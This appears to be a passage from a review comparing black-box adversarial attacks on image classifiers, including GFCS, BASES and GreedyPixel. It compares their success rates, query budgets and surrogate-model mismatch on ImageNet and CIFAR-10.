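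Choosing a surrogate requires some idea of how the victim was trained. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates reduced the success rate of BASES from 81.08% to 17.94%, while TREMBA kept most of its success. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained could put both kinds of surrogate in one pool. GFCS would use at most two queries on each unhelpful surrogate before moving on to the next. A mixed pool would hurt BASES more, because the unhelpful half would affect every early image. Djilani and colleagues report results for the two kinds of surrogate separately and do not test a mixed pool.

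### GFCS against GreedyPixel

Wang and colleagues used GFCS as a baseline for GreedyPixel, a score-based attack that changes one pixel at a time. GreedyPixel uses a surrogate's gradient only to decide the order of the pixels. At each pixel, the attacker raises or lowers each of the three colour values by the full norm bound and queries all eight combinations. The attacker keeps the best one if it improves the victim's loss, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged.

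GreedyPixel is simpler than TREMBA in that it requires no training, but it needs many queries. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attacker can visit only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image.

Wang and colleagues attacked three ordinary victims on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an l-infinity bound of 4 and up to 20,000 queries per image:

| Victim model | GFCS, success rate | GFCS, mean queries | GreedyPixel, success rate | GreedyPixel, mean queries |
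|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.2% | 12,217 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.0% | 15,769 | 37.8% | 16,096 |
| VGG-19 | 71.5% | 6,198 | 84.7% | 6,662 |

GreedyPixel succeeded more often on every victim, with only slightly more queries on average. But the means appear to count each failure as about 20,000 queries, which hides a large difference in speed. On ResNet-50, failures alone would contribute about 11,560 queries to GFCS's mean, which leaves about 1,600 queries per successful attack. The same calculation for GreedyPixel gives about 8,600. On the other two victims, successful GFCS attacks were about four and six times faster than GreedyPixel's. This is a more extreme form of the familiar trade-off, in which GFCS succeeds sooner but fails on more images.

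GFCS did far worse in these tests than in the original ones, where it succeeded on 99.85% of images against ResNet-50 with a median of four queries. The tighter norm bound explains part of the difference. Under an l-infinity bound of 4, an attack can move a 224-pixel image an l2 distance of at most 6.1, about half of what Lord and colleagues allowed, and only by changing every colour value by the maximum.

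The surrogate was probably a greater handicap. To make the comparison even, Wang and colleagues gave all the ImageNet attacks the same surrogate, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, but the victims were ordinary networks. BASES lost most of its success to the same mismatch in Djilani and colleagues' tests. The mismatch affects GFCS and GreedyPixel very differently, because GFCS takes all its directions from the surrogate, while GreedyPixel uses the surrogate only to decide the order in which it tries pixels.

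Wang and colleagues found that GreedyPixel relies little on that pixel order. Against ResNet-50, it succeeded on 54.9% of images with pixels in random order, 60.0% when the ConvNeXt chose the order, and 86.1% when the victim's own gradients did. GreedyPixel without a surrogate therefore beat GFCS with a badly matched one. How it would compare with GFCS using a well-matched surrogate remains open.

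It is also unclear how well GFCS was tuned. Cai and colleagues had retuned its step length for the l-infinity norm, but Wang and colleagues don't give a step length for GFCS when describing their experiments. They checked two other baselines, DeCoWA and SQBA, by using the victim itself as the surrogate, which raised their success rates on ResNet-50 to 94.9% and 99.6%, but they don't report the same check for GFCS.

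Even with this handicap, GFCS did much better than the other rivals under the same norm bound. On ResNet-50, the next best was SQBA, which sees only the victim's top label, at 21.6%. Three recent transfer attacks reached between 8.0% and 19.5%. GFCS evidently used the victim's scores to get some benefit from a surrogate that was a poor guide by itself.

GreedyPixel's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 89.2% with a limit of 50,000 queries to 98.1% with 100,000. It is therefore the better choice for an attacker with no suitable surrogate and almost unlimited queries. It was also about ten times faster per image than GFCS on ResNet-50 (26 seconds against 259), because the attacker can send the eight candidates for each pixel together.

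### Robust victims with small images

Wang and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained victims on CIFAR-10, using 20,000 queries per image. They left GFCS out of the CIFAR-10 tests because its public code didn't support that dataset. The results still show what a score-based attack can achieve when the budget is large and the images are small:

| Attack | First robust victim | Second robust victim | Third robust victim |
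|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, with the victim's gradients | 16.7% | 14.2% | 21.8% |
| GreedyPixel | 16.4% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| MCG | 15.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

GreedyPixel almost matched the white-box attack on all three. MCG, which trains a generator with meta-learning, was close behind. Success rates on these victims are therefore low mostly because there are few adversarial examples within the norm bound. In Djilani and colleagues' ImageNet tests, by contrast, BASES missed most of the examples that AutoAttack found.

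A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so GreedyPixel can visit each one more than twice within 20,000 queries. The same number of queries covers about 5% of the pixels in an ImageNet image. Good surrogate directions therefore matter much more for large images, where an attacker can't test every pixel.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 victim model, MCG succeeded on 99.5% of images with an average of 745 queries, while GreedyPixel succeeded on all of them with an average of 1,997. Training saved queries in this test, but the comparison didn't include GFCS or BASES, so it doesn't show that MCG beats either of them.

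### Related comparisons

Some later work is relevant to the plain methods but does not test them. *BlackboxBench* only describes BASES. Djilani and colleagues note that the same benchmark, like their own work, found better transfer between models with compatible training.

*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) provides separate evidence that a mismatch between surrogate and victim makes attacks less efficient. Bayesian optimisation uses past queries to build a statistical model of the victim's loss and choose the next query. P-BO, the paper's method, also uses a surrogate's loss and adjusts its weight. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained surrogate still improved on Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate, but it was much less efficient than ordinary surrogates. The paper attributes this to the two kinds of model having very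 different loss landscapes. On ImageNet, P-BO worked well with ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and Swin surrogates, so the difference in training seems to have mattered more than these differences in architecture.

*SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, more directly supports the general case for simple methods. It compares ODS-RGF, a more specialised way of using surrogates, with Hybrid-Square, a simple change to Square Attack that combines it with adversarial examples computed on local models. Both used fewer queries than Square Attack alone, but Hybrid-Square did significantly better than ODS-RGF.

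That kind of combination did much worse than BASES in Cai and colleagues' targeted attacks. *SoK* recommends that researchers who propose an attack for one level of access also adapt simple attacks from other levels as baselines. For GFCS and BASES, an obvious baseline is Square Attack started from a perturbation computed on the same surrogates, with robust surrogates when the victim is robust.
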